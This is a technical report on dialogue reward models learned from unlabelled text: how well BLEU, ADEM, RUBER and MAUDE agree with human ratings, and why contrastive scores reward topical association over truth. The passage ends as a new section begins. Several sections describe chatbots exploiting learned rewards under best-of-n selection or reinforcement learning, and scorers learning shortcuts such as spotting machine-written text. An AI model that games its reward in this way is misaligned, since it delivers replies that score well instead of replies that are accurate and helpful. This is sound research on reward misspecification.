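# Learning a dialogue reward from unlabelled text: agreement with human judgements and the limits of such scores

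## What a dialogue reward is and how it is checked against human raters

A dialogue reward is a number that estimates the quality of a chatbot's reply or of a whole conversation. Developers use it to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several replies. When researchers use such a number only to compare systems, they call it a metric. Either way, it is a measurable proxy for what people want from a conversation.

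The best-known way to obtain such a reward starts with human raters. They rank replies, a neural network learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with that network. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the method behind ChatGPT. Since 2017, researchers have also tried to learn the score without raters, from unlabelled text, meaning conversations or documents that nobody has graded. One method trains a network to distinguish a conversation's actual reply from one taken at random from another conversation. Researchers still usually test such a score by checking whether it agrees with human raters.

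### One context and three replies

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives a short example. One speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. This conversation so far is called the *context*. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" A third reply, invented for this report, is "Nah, I hate that stuff, it gives me a rash." Most people would accept the first two and be puzzled by the third.

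A scorer has to turn that reaction into a number. In the simplest form it is a function of the context $c$ and the reply $r$:

$$f(c, r) \rightarrow s$$

Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) call a metric of this form *reference-free* in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. Other metrics also need a reference reply $g$ that a human gave, so they have the form $f(c, r, g) \rightarrow s$.

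Scoring a reply against a single reference can favour nonsense over a good reply. BLEU, a metric that dialogue researchers borrowed from machine translation, is based on the share of the reply's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. (BLEU-2 goes up to pairs of words, BLEU-4 up to sequences of four.) The chatbot's remark about the Turing film has no word in common with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. The rash reply is nonsense, but it shares five of its ten words and four of its nine word pairs with the reference, which gives a BLEU-2 of $\sqrt{5/10 \times 4/9} \approx 0.47$. There are far more good ways to continue a conversation than to translate a sentence, and one recorded reply covers almost none of them.

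Embedding metrics allow a reply to match the reference without using the same words. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed so that words from similar surroundings get similar vectors, and measure how close the reply's vectors are to those of the reference. They still ignore the conversation that came before the reply.

Metrics also differ in where the score comes from. BLEU is a fixed rule, some metrics learn from human ratings, and others learn from unlabelled text, as RUBER does with its randomly chosen replies. Where the score comes from doesn't determine whether a metric uses a reference. RUBER learns without ratings, yet half of it compares the reply with a reference. Of the 23 metrics that Yeh and colleagues compared, 12 were reference-free. Being reference-free matters more for a reward than for a metric, because when a chatbot talks to a new user, there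 is no recorded human reply to compare its reply with.

### Correlation, worked through on five replies

To check a metric, researchers collect replies, ask people to rate them, run the metric on the same replies and compute how closely the two lists of numbers agree. The Pearson correlation measures how near the pairs lie to a straight line. With metric scores $s_i$, human ratings $q_i$ and their means $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{q}$, it is

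$$r_P = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(q_i - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \; \sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks. If there are no ties among $n$ replies, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of reply $i$, it reduces to

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Take five invented replies:

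| Reply | Human rating (also its rank) | Metric score | Rank by metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |

The mean is 3 for the ratings and 0.4 for the scores. The products of the deviations add up to 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.9, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the ratings and 0.5 for the scores. The Pearson correlation is therefore $1.9/\sqrt{10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.85$. The two rankings differ by one place for B and one place for C, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.90$.

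If the metric gave reply E a 5.0 instead of a 1.0, Pearson would drop to 0.74, but Spearman would stay the same because the order would not change. Neither measure changes if every score is halved or shifted by a constant. So a metric that scores every reply between 2.6 and 3.0 on a five-point scale can still correlate well with human ratings, provided it gives higher scores to the replies people rate higher.

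### Turns, dialogues and systems

A correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without knowing what each data point represents. At *turn level* it is a single reply in its context, at *dialogue level* a whole conversation, and at *system level* one chatbot, with its scores averaged over many replies.

High agreement with human raters on single turns does not imply high agreement on whole dialogues, or the reverse. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), crowd workers graded single turns of conversations that other workers had already rated as wholes. Even these human turn grades, when averaged, correlated only moderately with the overall ratings (Pearson 0.45, Spearman 0.48). Consistent with this, *FineD-Eval* (2022) found that metrics designed to score a full dialogue agreed better with raters on multi-turn conversations than turn-level metrics did.

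System-level figures are usually the highest, because averaging cancels the errors on single replies. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, show the gap on a question-answering task. The systems' average scores on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap metric, agreed well with their average human ratings, but the correlation across individual answers from one of those systems was 0.31. ROUGE-L was fairly reliable for identifying bad answers but often gave good ones low scores. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but scored below 0.5.

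The number of systems also matters. Two points always lie on a line, so unless the systems tie, comparing only two gives a correlation of 1 or −1 however good or bad the metric is.

### How far raters agree with each other

People who rate the same reply often give different numbers, and this puts a ceiling on any metric. Suppose each rating is the reply's true average rating $q$ plus a personal deviation $e$ that has nothing to do with the metric. The deviations make the ratings more spread out without bringing them any closer to the metric's scores. If $\gamma$ is the variance of $e$ divided by the variance of $q$, then

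$$\text{corr}(s, q + e) = \frac{\text{corr}(s, q)}{\sqrt{1 + \gamma}}$$

When Chaganty and colleagues had people rate the overall quality of machine-written summaries, both variances were 0.28, so $\gamma$ was 1. A metric that reproduced the true averages perfectly would then have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with single ratings. Averaging over $k$ raters divides $\gamma$ by $k$, so with three raters the maximum correlation rises to about 0.87.

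A turn-level correlation of 0.4 can be less bad than it looks if each reply has only one human rating, since single ratings are noisy, but not if it is computed against the average of twenty ratings per reply.

### The result that started the search

By 2016 many researchers were judging chatbots with BLEU and similar metrics. Liu and colleagues tested whether this made sense, using casual conversations from Twitter and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with a computer operating system. For each collection they took 20 contexts with five replies each: a random message from elsewhere in the data, a reply written by a person, two from systems that retrieve an existing message, and one from HRED, a neural network that generates a new one. They chose the replies to range from nonsense to good.

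Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest. The median Cohen's kappa was about 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.387 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
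| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.139 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| METEOR (overlap, with synonyms) | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | 0.197 | −0.139 | −0.163 |
| Embedding, greedy matching | 0.212 | 0.199 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Embedding, vector extrema | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.092 | −0.003 |

On Twitter the best metric reached 0.39. On Ubuntu no correlation differed significantly from zero. Noisy raters cannot explain this. When the researchers split the raters at random into two halves, the halves agreed with each other at a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on both collections, since with about a dozen people on each side most personal deviations cancel out. (They also list a Pearson correlation of 1.0 for the same split, which looks like a slip.)

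The 0.39 overstated BLEU's agreement with people. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) noticed that every message in the data began with a speaker marker left over from preprocessing. When they removed the markers and recomputed the correlations, BLEU-2's fell to 0.065 (Spearman) and 0.080 (Pearson), so most of BLEU's apparent agreement had come from matching markers.

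The embedding metrics in the study also separated some systems very cleanly. On Twitter, HRED scored 0.599 on the embedding average and a simple retrieval system scored 0.483, each with an error margin of 0.002. Such a clear gap does not by itself show that the metric measures quality, because it can reflect a consistent difference that people do not care about.

In their survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) objected that the test was unfair to BLEU, which its inventors meant for whole collections of text. They cited an earlier study of Twitter replies, with Galley as first author, in which the Spearman correlation of such metrics with human ratings rose from 0.1 on single sentences to nearly 0.5 on sets of 100 replies. Lowe and colleagues had noted that this study filtered its data for high-quality reference replies, so its figures probably overstate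 how well the metrics perform. The objection is still sound for comparing systems, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a reward, which has to grade single replies.

Liu and colleagues suggested that a scorer could take the context into account and learn from data, either by distinguishing machine replies from human ones or by imitating collected ratings. They also raised the possibility that learning to judge replies is no easier than learning to write them.

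### ADEM and the price of ratings

The following year, several of the same researchers trained a model, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), on human ratings. The ratings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Lowe and colleagues took 1,026 Twitter contexts and four replies to each, one from a person, one from HRED and one from each of two retrieval systems. The workers rated the quality of each of the 4,104 replies from 1 to 5. The researchers used 2,872 of these examples for training and kept 616 for the final test.

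ADEM first turns the context, the reply and the reference into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The network that does this had already learned from unlabelled Twitter conversations, by predicting the next message. The score is then

$$\text{score}(c, r, g) = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{T} M \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{g}^{T} N \mathbf{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. The matrices $M$ and $N$ are the only parts that the ratings determine. Training adjusts them to make the squared difference between score and human rating small, with a penalty on large values. A reply scores high if, after these transformations, its vector resembles those of the context and the reference. The vectors had 50 entries each, so the ratings had to fix two 50-by-50 matrices, 5,000 numbers in all.

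On the test replies, ADEM's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.428 (Spearman) and 0.436 (Pearson), compared with 0.051 and 0.120 for BLEU-2. A version that didn't use the reference reply still reached 0.366 and 0.363, which was encouraging for scoring without references. Because each reply had only one rating, the highest achievable correlation was well below 1.

The system-level Pearson correlation of 0.954 is weaker evidence because it rests on only four points, even though it looks far more impressive. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, a sample of four points is equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1. About one unrelated metric in twenty would therefore show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, by chance.

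A scorer is only useful if it works on systems that did not supply its training data. To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on three sources of replies and tested it on the fourth. The Spearman correlation fell from above 0.4 to an average of 0.145, and for one of the retrieval systems it was 0.026. This is a large drop, although some drop was to be expected because the replies of a single system vary less in quality than a mixture does. One of the model's makers later wrote on the site ML Retrospectives that ADEM had shown no correlation with the ratings from the 2016 study, that the paper had left this out, and that nobody was known to have used the model to evaluate a dialogue system.

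According to the retrospective, the dataset was too small, and it was biased towards short replies because poorly paid workers had written the human replies as quickly as they could. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped, since training on half the data already gave a Spearman correlation of 0.400. The dataset needed more variety, with other topics, other systems and several raters per reply.

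Collecting varied ratings costs money. Chaganty and colleagues paid about $0.15 for each rating of a short summary, and about $0.40 when the worker also had to correct it. At the lower price, ADEM's 4,104 ratings would cost about $600. That is modest, but Lowe and colleagues were already saving money by taking only one rating per reply. Thorough evaluation costs more. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) reports that human evaluation in WMT, a machine-translation contest, takes thousands of judgements per system. Yeh and colleagues are more concerned that a metric trained on ratings may overfit to the topics and chatbots in the rated sample, and then need new ratings whenever either changes. Most later metrics learn from unlabelled conversations instead, because these are plentiful and cover a wide range of subjects.

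### From score to reward

A score is commonly used in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n selection, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot generates $n$ replies to the same context, the scorer grades them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does change it. Here the chatbot is a *policy*, a rule that produces a reply for each context, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The policy produces a reply, the scorer grades it, and the training procedure makes well-graded replies more probable and badly graded ones less so. Repeated many times, this pushes up the expected reward

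$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\,[f(c, r)]$$

that is, the average score of the replies that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives. The number of replies involved rules out a human judge for each. Gao and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to train on even thousands or tens of thousands of turns with real users. At $0.15 a rating, a run of a million replies would cost $150,000. An automatic score is close to free, hence the wish to use one.

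Both uses require more of the score than measurement does. In measurement, errors on single replies partly cancel in the average. Selection takes the reply with the highest score, which may be high because the reply is good or because the scorer overrated it. If a scorer ranks a thousand replies to one context perfectly, except that it puts the worst reply first, its Spearman correlation with human judgement is 0.994. Best-of-n selection over the whole thousand still returns the worst reply every time.

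RL adds another difficulty because the policy changes during training. The scorer may have agreed with human raters on earlier chatbots' replies, but training then steers the policy towards new replies on which that agreement was never tested. ADEM's weak results on unfamiliar systems suggest how quickly agreement can fade. Gao and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system can exploit a learned metric, with its thousands or millions of parameters, in many more ways than a simple rule like BLEU, and that this can happen without the developer noticing. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Gupta and colleagues (2019) searched 470,000 Twitter messages for the replies that ADEM scored highest, which is in effect best-of-$n$ selection with a very large $n$. People rated 250 of these replies at an average of 1.9 out of 5.

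## Training a scorer to tell real replies from random ones

ADEM learned from 2,872 human ratings. In the same year, *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) presented a metric that needed no human ratings. RUBER, short for "Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine", blends two scores. The reference score compares a candidate reply with the reference reply. The query score compares the candidate with the *query*, the single message it answers. Only the query score comes from a trained network.

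### The reference score

The reference score is computed by a fixed rule, similar to the embedding metrics that Liu and colleagues tested. Every word has a vector of 50 numbers, computed from unrated forum text. RUBER represents a reply by the largest and smallest values in each position across its words' vectors. If a reply's two words have the vectors (0.2, −0.5) and (0.7, 0.1), the largest values are (0.7, 0.1) and the smallest are (0.2, −0.5), so the reply's vector is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5). Common words tend to have vectors near zero, so the extremes come mostly from rarer words, which carry more of the meaning.

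The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the candidate $r$ and that of the reference $g$:

$$s_R(g, r) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_g^{T} \mathbf{v}_r}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_g \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_r \rVert}$$

Like the earlier embedding metrics, it penalises a good reply that makes a different point from the reference. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks "Why not adopt one?" and the reference reply is that it is hard to find one. "Pappilon is a rare breed" is also a sensible answer, but it has little in common with the reference.

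### The query score and its random negatives

For the query score, a recurrent network reads the query word by word in both directions and turns it into a vector $\mathbf{c}$. It does the same for the reply, which gives $\mathbf{r}$. A smaller network takes both vectors and the product $\mathbf{c}^{T} M \mathbf{r}$, which ADEM also used, and produces a score $s_U(c, r)$ between 0 and 1.

The training data were 1,449,218 pairs of a query and its reply from Douban, a Chinese online forum. For each pair, the training procedure picks another reply $r^-$ at random from the collection. This *random negative* serves as the example of a bad reply. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the *margin loss*

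$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s_U(c, r) + s_U(c, r^-)\}$$

The real reply must score at least the margin $\Delta$ higher than the random one, and $\Delta$ is 0.05 in the version that Tao, Mou and colleagues (2018) published at a conference a year later. If the real reply scores 0.57 and the random one 0.55, the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the two scores apart. If the real reply scores 0.62 instead, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

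Nobody checks that the random reply is bad. "I don't know" suits many queries, so it will sometimes be the bad example for a query it answers well.

RUBER rescales each of the two scores to the range from 0 to 1, then combines them by taking the smaller, the larger, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean. With a reference score of 0.2 and a query score of 0.8, these methods give 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively.

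### Nine volunteers

Tao and colleagues tested RUBER on two chatbots, one that retrieves existing replies by matching keywords and one that generates new replies with a neural network. For each chatbot, nine volunteers rated 300 replies as bad (0), borderline (1) or good (2).

| Metric | Retrieval, Pearson | Retrieval, Spearman | Generation, Pearson | Generation, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.224 | 0.239 | −0.001 | 0.055 |
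| ROUGE | 0.284 | 0.270 | 0.175 | 0.252 |
| Reference score | 0.284 | 0.321 | 0.343 | 0.322 |
| Cosine of query and reply, no training | 0.225 | 0.279 | 0.381 | 0.358 |
| Query score | 0.428 | 0.434 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| RUBER, larger of the two | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.387 | 0.362 |
| RUBER, smaller of the two | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.452 |
| RUBER, geometric mean | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.452 | 0.449 |
| RUBER, arithmetic mean | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.451 | 0.446 |
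| Two volunteers, average over all pairs | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.469 | 0.471 |

The query score accounts for most of the correlation with human judgements. Adding the reference raises the Pearson correlation by only 0.03 or 0.04, less than the sampling error of a correlation on 300 replies (about 0.05). Training helped a lot on retrieved replies but little on generated ones, where the cosine between query and reply alone already gives a correlation of 0.381. The cosine is less useful on retrieved replies, possibly because the retrieval system picks replies that share keywords with the query, so nearly all of them resemble it, whether good or bad.

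Tao and colleagues describe RUBER's agreement as near-human, because its correlation of 0.46 is close to the 0.49 between two volunteers. This comparison makes RUBER look better than it is, because the 0.49 compares one person's noisy ratings with another's, whereas RUBER's scores are compared with the average of nine people. In the noise model from the previous section, two raters correlate at $1/(1+\gamma)$, so 0.49 implies that $\gamma$ is about 1.03. A perfect metric would then correlate at $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.03/9} \approx 0.95$ with the nine-person average, and a single volunteer would correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other eight, well above RUBER's 0.46. RUBER was still about as good as ADEM had been on ADEM's own test data, without training on any human ratings, though the two figures come from different languages and rating schemes.

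In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) independently tested RUBER on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with human judgements on 90 replies. Thirteen of these were the reference replies themselves, which are trivial to recognise by comparison with the reference. Without them, the reference score's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.12, while the query score's rose from 0.35 to 0.43. With only 77 replies left, 0.12 is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence on the reference's value is mixed, however, because Tao and colleagues found it more useful even though all the replies in their test came from chatbots.

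RUBER was also less accurate on datasets it wasn't trained on. When Tao and colleagues applied the version trained on Douban to another Chinese forum, Baidu Tieba, without retraining it, the query score's Pearson correlation with human ratings of generated replies dropped from 0.41 to 0.29, and the geometric mean's from 0.45 to 0.39. Zhao and colleagues saw much larger drops. A RUBER model trained on PersonaChat, a collection of English small talk between strangers, had a correlation of 0.58 on PersonaChat and 0.06 on DailyDialog.

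### MAUDE drops the reference

Live conversations have no reference replies, so only the query half of RUBER could serve as a reward in them. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) kept only that half and rebuilt it in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*. Their metric, MAUDE, scores a reply against the whole conversation so far.

MAUDE starts from DistilBERT, a compact version of the language network BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of general text. DistilBERT turns each message into a vector, which a learned mapping shortens from 768 numbers to 300. A recurrent network then reads the message vectors in order, so that the result can reflect how the conversation develops. Taking the largest value in each position and applying one more learned mapping gives a single context vector $\mathbf{h}_c$. With $\mathbf{h}_r$ for the reply, the score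 is

$$\text{score}(c, r) = \sigma\big(f([\mathbf{h}_r;\; \mathbf{h}_c;\; \mathbf{h}_r * \mathbf{h}_c;\; \mathbf{h}_r - \mathbf{h}_c])\big)$$

Here $*$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $f$ is a small network, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1.

Sinha and colleagues also used a wider range of bad examples. Their *syntactic* negatives are damaged copies of the real reply, with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Their *semantic* negatives are well-formed but belong to another conversation: a random human message, a random reply from a text-generating network, or a random message translated into another language and back. They translated the real reply back and forth in the same way to get a paraphrase, which they used as an additional good example.

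The loss is a *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for training a network to sort examples into two classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{score}(c, r) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat r}\,\log\big(1 - \text{score}(c, \hat r)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is a negative. (The published formula has $\log(-\text{score})$, which is undefined for a positive score and evidently a slip.) Fitting a model by having it distinguish data from artificial noise is known as *noise-contrastive estimation*.

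### What MAUDE detects

Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE on PersonaChat and measured how far its score drops when another message replaces the real reply. The score should drop a lot for the damaged and random replies but only a little for the paraphrase. They then repeated the training with only the semantic or only the syntactic negatives.

| Replacement for the real reply | All negatives | Semantic only | Syntactic only |
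|---|---|---|---|
| Random human message | 0.287 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Generated reply to another context | 0.585 | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Words shuffled | 0.726 | 0.209 | 0.928 |
| Some words dropped | 0.300 | 0.059 | 0.584 |
| Some words repeated | 0.872 | 0.349 | 0.981 |
| Paraphrase of the real reply | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| Generated reply to this context | 0.308 | 0.361 | 0.00 |

MAUDE mostly detects the kinds of fault it was trained on. When trained with only syntactic negatives, it gave a random human message an average score of 0.97, against 0.99 for the real reply. When trained with only semantic negatives, it scored replies with missing words almost as high as intact ones. Training with both covers all the faults, but the score then drops by only 0.287 for a random human message, compared with 0.40 when using semantic negatives alone.

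The last row of the table is more worrying. Sinha and colleagues counted a generated reply to the right context as equivalent to the real one, so its score should have stayed high. Instead it averaged 0.60, slightly below the 0.62 for a random, unrelated human message. The gap was much wider when they trained RUBER's query network on the same negatives, with averages of 0.09 for generated replies to the right context and 0.28 for random human messages. It is hard to believe that the generated replies, even if dull, were worse than irrelevant ones. The effect disappeared when they trained with only syntactic negatives, which contain no generated text. The networks probably learned to recognise machine writing because generated text appeared in training mainly as a bad example. A developer who used such a score as a reward would penalise a chatbot for producing machine-like text, regardless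 of what it said.

To compare MAUDE's scores with human ratings, Sinha and colleagues used conversations between humans and chatbots that Abigail See and colleagues published in 2019. The conversations cover 28 chatbot configurations, and the human participants rated each whole conversation on eight qualities. MAUDE's score for a conversation was the average over its turns. The table gives Spearman correlations with ratings adjusted for how strict each rater was. "DistilBERT only" is a model without the recurrent network, and the RUBER column is again the query network with MAUDE's negatives and loss.

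| Quality | MAUDE | DistilBERT only | RUBER's query network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitiveness | 0.728 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Fluency | 0.370 | 0.443 | 0.322 |
| Interestingness | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| Engagingness | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Making sense | 0.208 | 0.256 | 0.000 |
| Listening | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.061 |
| Humanness | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.057 |
| Avoiding repetition | −0.035 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
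| Mean | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.199 |

MAUDE's small lead comes from inquisitiveness in Sinha and colleagues' table, although they credit it to interestingness and engagingness. Without inquisitiveness, the mean correlations are 0.175 for MAUDE and 0.177 for DistilBERT alone, so the recurrent network adds nothing. The correlations for "making sense" and "listening" are low for a metric trained to recognise replies that belong to their context. Averaging over turns may be part of the reason, since even human grades of single turns agree only moderately with ratings of whole conversations. The correlation for repetition is near zero, which fits a conversation Sinha and colleagues show in which MAUDE did not react to duplicated messages.

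They suggested MAUDE as a reward for training chatbots but left that to future work, which others have since taken up.

### The score that cross-entropy training aims for

We can calculate what a perfectly trained scorer would measure if the negatives are purely random. Let $p(r \mid c)$ be the probability that people answer context $c$ with reply $r$, and let $p(r)$ be the share of $r$ among all replies in the collection. A random negative is drawn from $p(r)$, whatever the context.

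Let $s$ be the score before the squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, so that $\sigma(s)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the reply is real. With one random negative for each real reply, the pair $(c, r)$ turns up as a real example in proportion to $p(r \mid c)$ and as a bad one in proportion to $p(r)$. Its share of the loss is

$$-\,p(r \mid c)\,\log \sigma(s) \;-\; p(r)\,\log\big(1 - \sigma(s)\big)$$

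Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $-p(r \mid c)\,(1 - \sigma(s)) + p(r)\,\sigma(s) = 0$. Hence

$$\sigma(s^*) = \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r \mid c) + p(r)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^*(c, r) = \log p(r \mid c) - \log p(r)$$

Using $K$ negatives for each real reply only lowers the score by the constant $\log K$. Without that constant, the score is the *pointwise mutual information* between the reply and its context, which measures how strongly the two are associated. This measure is positive if the reply is more common after this context than elsewhere and zero if the context makes no difference. Quality affects the score only through how often people say something.

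The result holds for three common losses:

- *Binary cross-entropy*, as above, where the network judges one pair at a time. The constant is the same for every context.
- *Ranking cross-entropy*, where the network has to pick the real reply from a group that also contains $K$ random ones. Adding the same number to every score in the group changes nothing, so the constant can differ from one context to the next.
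- *Pairwise logistic loss*, $-\log \sigma\big(s(c, r) - s(c, r^-)\big)$, which developers also use to train reward models on ranked pairs. Here too the constant can differ between contexts when both replies belong to the same one.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove the pairwise case for scorers of image captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, and the argument also applies to dialogue. They also note that the method works on web documents, with a text's actual continuation in place of the real reply.

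All three results assume unlimited data, a network flexible enough to give every pair its own score, and random replies that could also occur after the context. Real networks only approximate these conditions, and the choice of loss can then matter. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that, as data grow, the ranking loss leads to the correct model under weaker assumptions than the binary loss requires.

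RUBER's margin loss is not on the list. Suppose that only replies A and B could follow a query, and that A has the higher ratio $p(r \mid c)/p(r)$. The margin loss is lowest when A's score is exactly 0.05 above B's, whether A's ratio is twice B's or two thousand times B's. With cross-entropy, the scores would differ by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in the first case and $\log 2000 \approx 7.6$ in the second. With three or more replies, the gaps between scores cannot all be 0.05, so the optimum can no longer be found by looking at one pair at a time. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) likewise concludes that the hinge loss, which is the margin loss with $\Delta = 1$, has to be analysed over the whole distribution.

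The margin loss shares one weakness with cross-entropy. If two replies have the same ratio, there is always a best solution that gives them the same score. This is because the loss is convex, so replacing both scores with their average, weighted by $p(r)$, never increases it.

### A true, a false and an evasive reply

Suppose one context in a thousand is the question "When does the pharmacy on Mill Street close?" and the right answer is six o'clock. The probabilities below are invented.

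| Reply | $p(r \mid c)$ | $p(r)$ | Ratio | Score $s^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Mill Street pharmacy closes at six." | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| "The Mill Street pharmacy closes at nine." | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| "I'm not sure, sorry." | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The true and false replies get the same score. People give the true one four times as often after this question, but it is also four times as common in the whole collection, so the ratio $p(r \mid c)/p(r)$ is the same for both. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $p(c \mid r)/p(c)$. Here $p(c) = 0.001$. If a reply only ever follows this question, then $p(c \mid r) = 1$, so the ratio is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ and the score is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.91$, however often people give that reply. A bizarre answer that one person gave once, to this question, would get the same score.

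The false reply would even score higher than the true one if people also used the true sentence in other conversations, so that the true sentence's overall share doubled to 0.0008. Its ratio would then fall to 500 and its score to 6.21.

The evasive reply, "I'm not sure", scores low because it is common in the training text, so it is often drawn as a random negative. Penalising such replies is often useful, since chatbots tend to give too many generic ones. Here it is harmful, because someone who needs medicine at eight in the evening is better off with "I'm not sure" than with the wrong closing time for the pharmacy.

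Li and colleagues show that the tie is general. In their model, a reply has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and the share of correct replies is the same for every topic and context. That share is a factor in both $p(r \mid c)$ and $p(r)$, so it cancels in their ratio, leaving only the association between topic and context.

Such a score can still agree with human ratings, because much of what people dislike in casual conversation is irrelevance. When Zhao and colleagues had people rate the same replies for appropriateness and relevance, the two ratings correlated at 0.91. A scorer that cannot tell true statements from false ones can therefore still do well on a test in which most bad replies are off-topic.

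### What harder negatives change

If the negatives come from some other distribution $q(r \mid c)$, the same calculation gives

$$s^*(c, r) = \log p(r \mid c) - \log q(r \mid c)$$

The scorer learns whatever distinguishes the real replies from the particular negatives used in training. MAUDE's target has this form, where $q$ is a mixture of damaged, generated and random replies.

One way to break the tie between the two closing times is to change a single fact in each real reply and use the result as its negative. "Closes at six" is then paired with "closes at nine", and the topic no longer helps. Some people in the data were wrong, so for them the false version counts as the good example. Let $\eta$ be the share who gave the true answer, here 0.40 out of 0.50, or 0.8. Under the pairwise logistic loss, Li and colleagues show, the true reply ends up ahead by

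$$\log \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

The method needs no human labels, but it depends on most people in the training text being right. If most of them said the pharmacy closed at nine, replies giving that time would score higher even if it were wrong.

Li and colleagues also compared negatives in practice, by training a model to score image captions. They tested it on a benchmark of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. With captions of other images as negatives, the trained model told good examples from bad ones 99% of the time but agreed with people on only 55.9% of the benchmark pairs. The same kind of model without this training agreed on 56.3%. Li and colleagues blame the captions' length and style, which gave the model a shortcut. With edited captions as negatives, agreement was 58.2%.

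Training on negatives written by a model worked much worse. A scorer trained to prefer human captions to a model's own captions agreed with people on only 36% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. It had learned to recognise human authorship, which did not help on a benchmark where both answers came from models. MAUDE's results for generated replies show the same problem.

A scorer that can spot edited negatives may still fail to choose more accurate captions. Li and colleagues planted copies with a single error among captions that a model had written, and their scorers preferred the original to its copy at least 93% of the time. When an edit left the caption true, the smaller of two scorers chose the original only 51% of the time, so the scorers were not simply recognising edits. But when the same scorers picked the best of 16 captions for an image, their choices mentioned objects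 that were not in the picture about as often as the model's default caption did.

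## A reward that counts human replies, and its reported correlation of 0.9

RUBER and MAUDE began as metrics. Other researchers designed rewards from the start, and some trained chatbots on them before anyone had checked whether the rewards agreed with human ratings.

### A hand-built reward and a classifier

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, picked three properties of a good reply $r$ and wrote a formula for each. The reward is a weighted sum of the three formulas, $0.25 f_1 + 0.25 f_2 + 0.5 f_3$.

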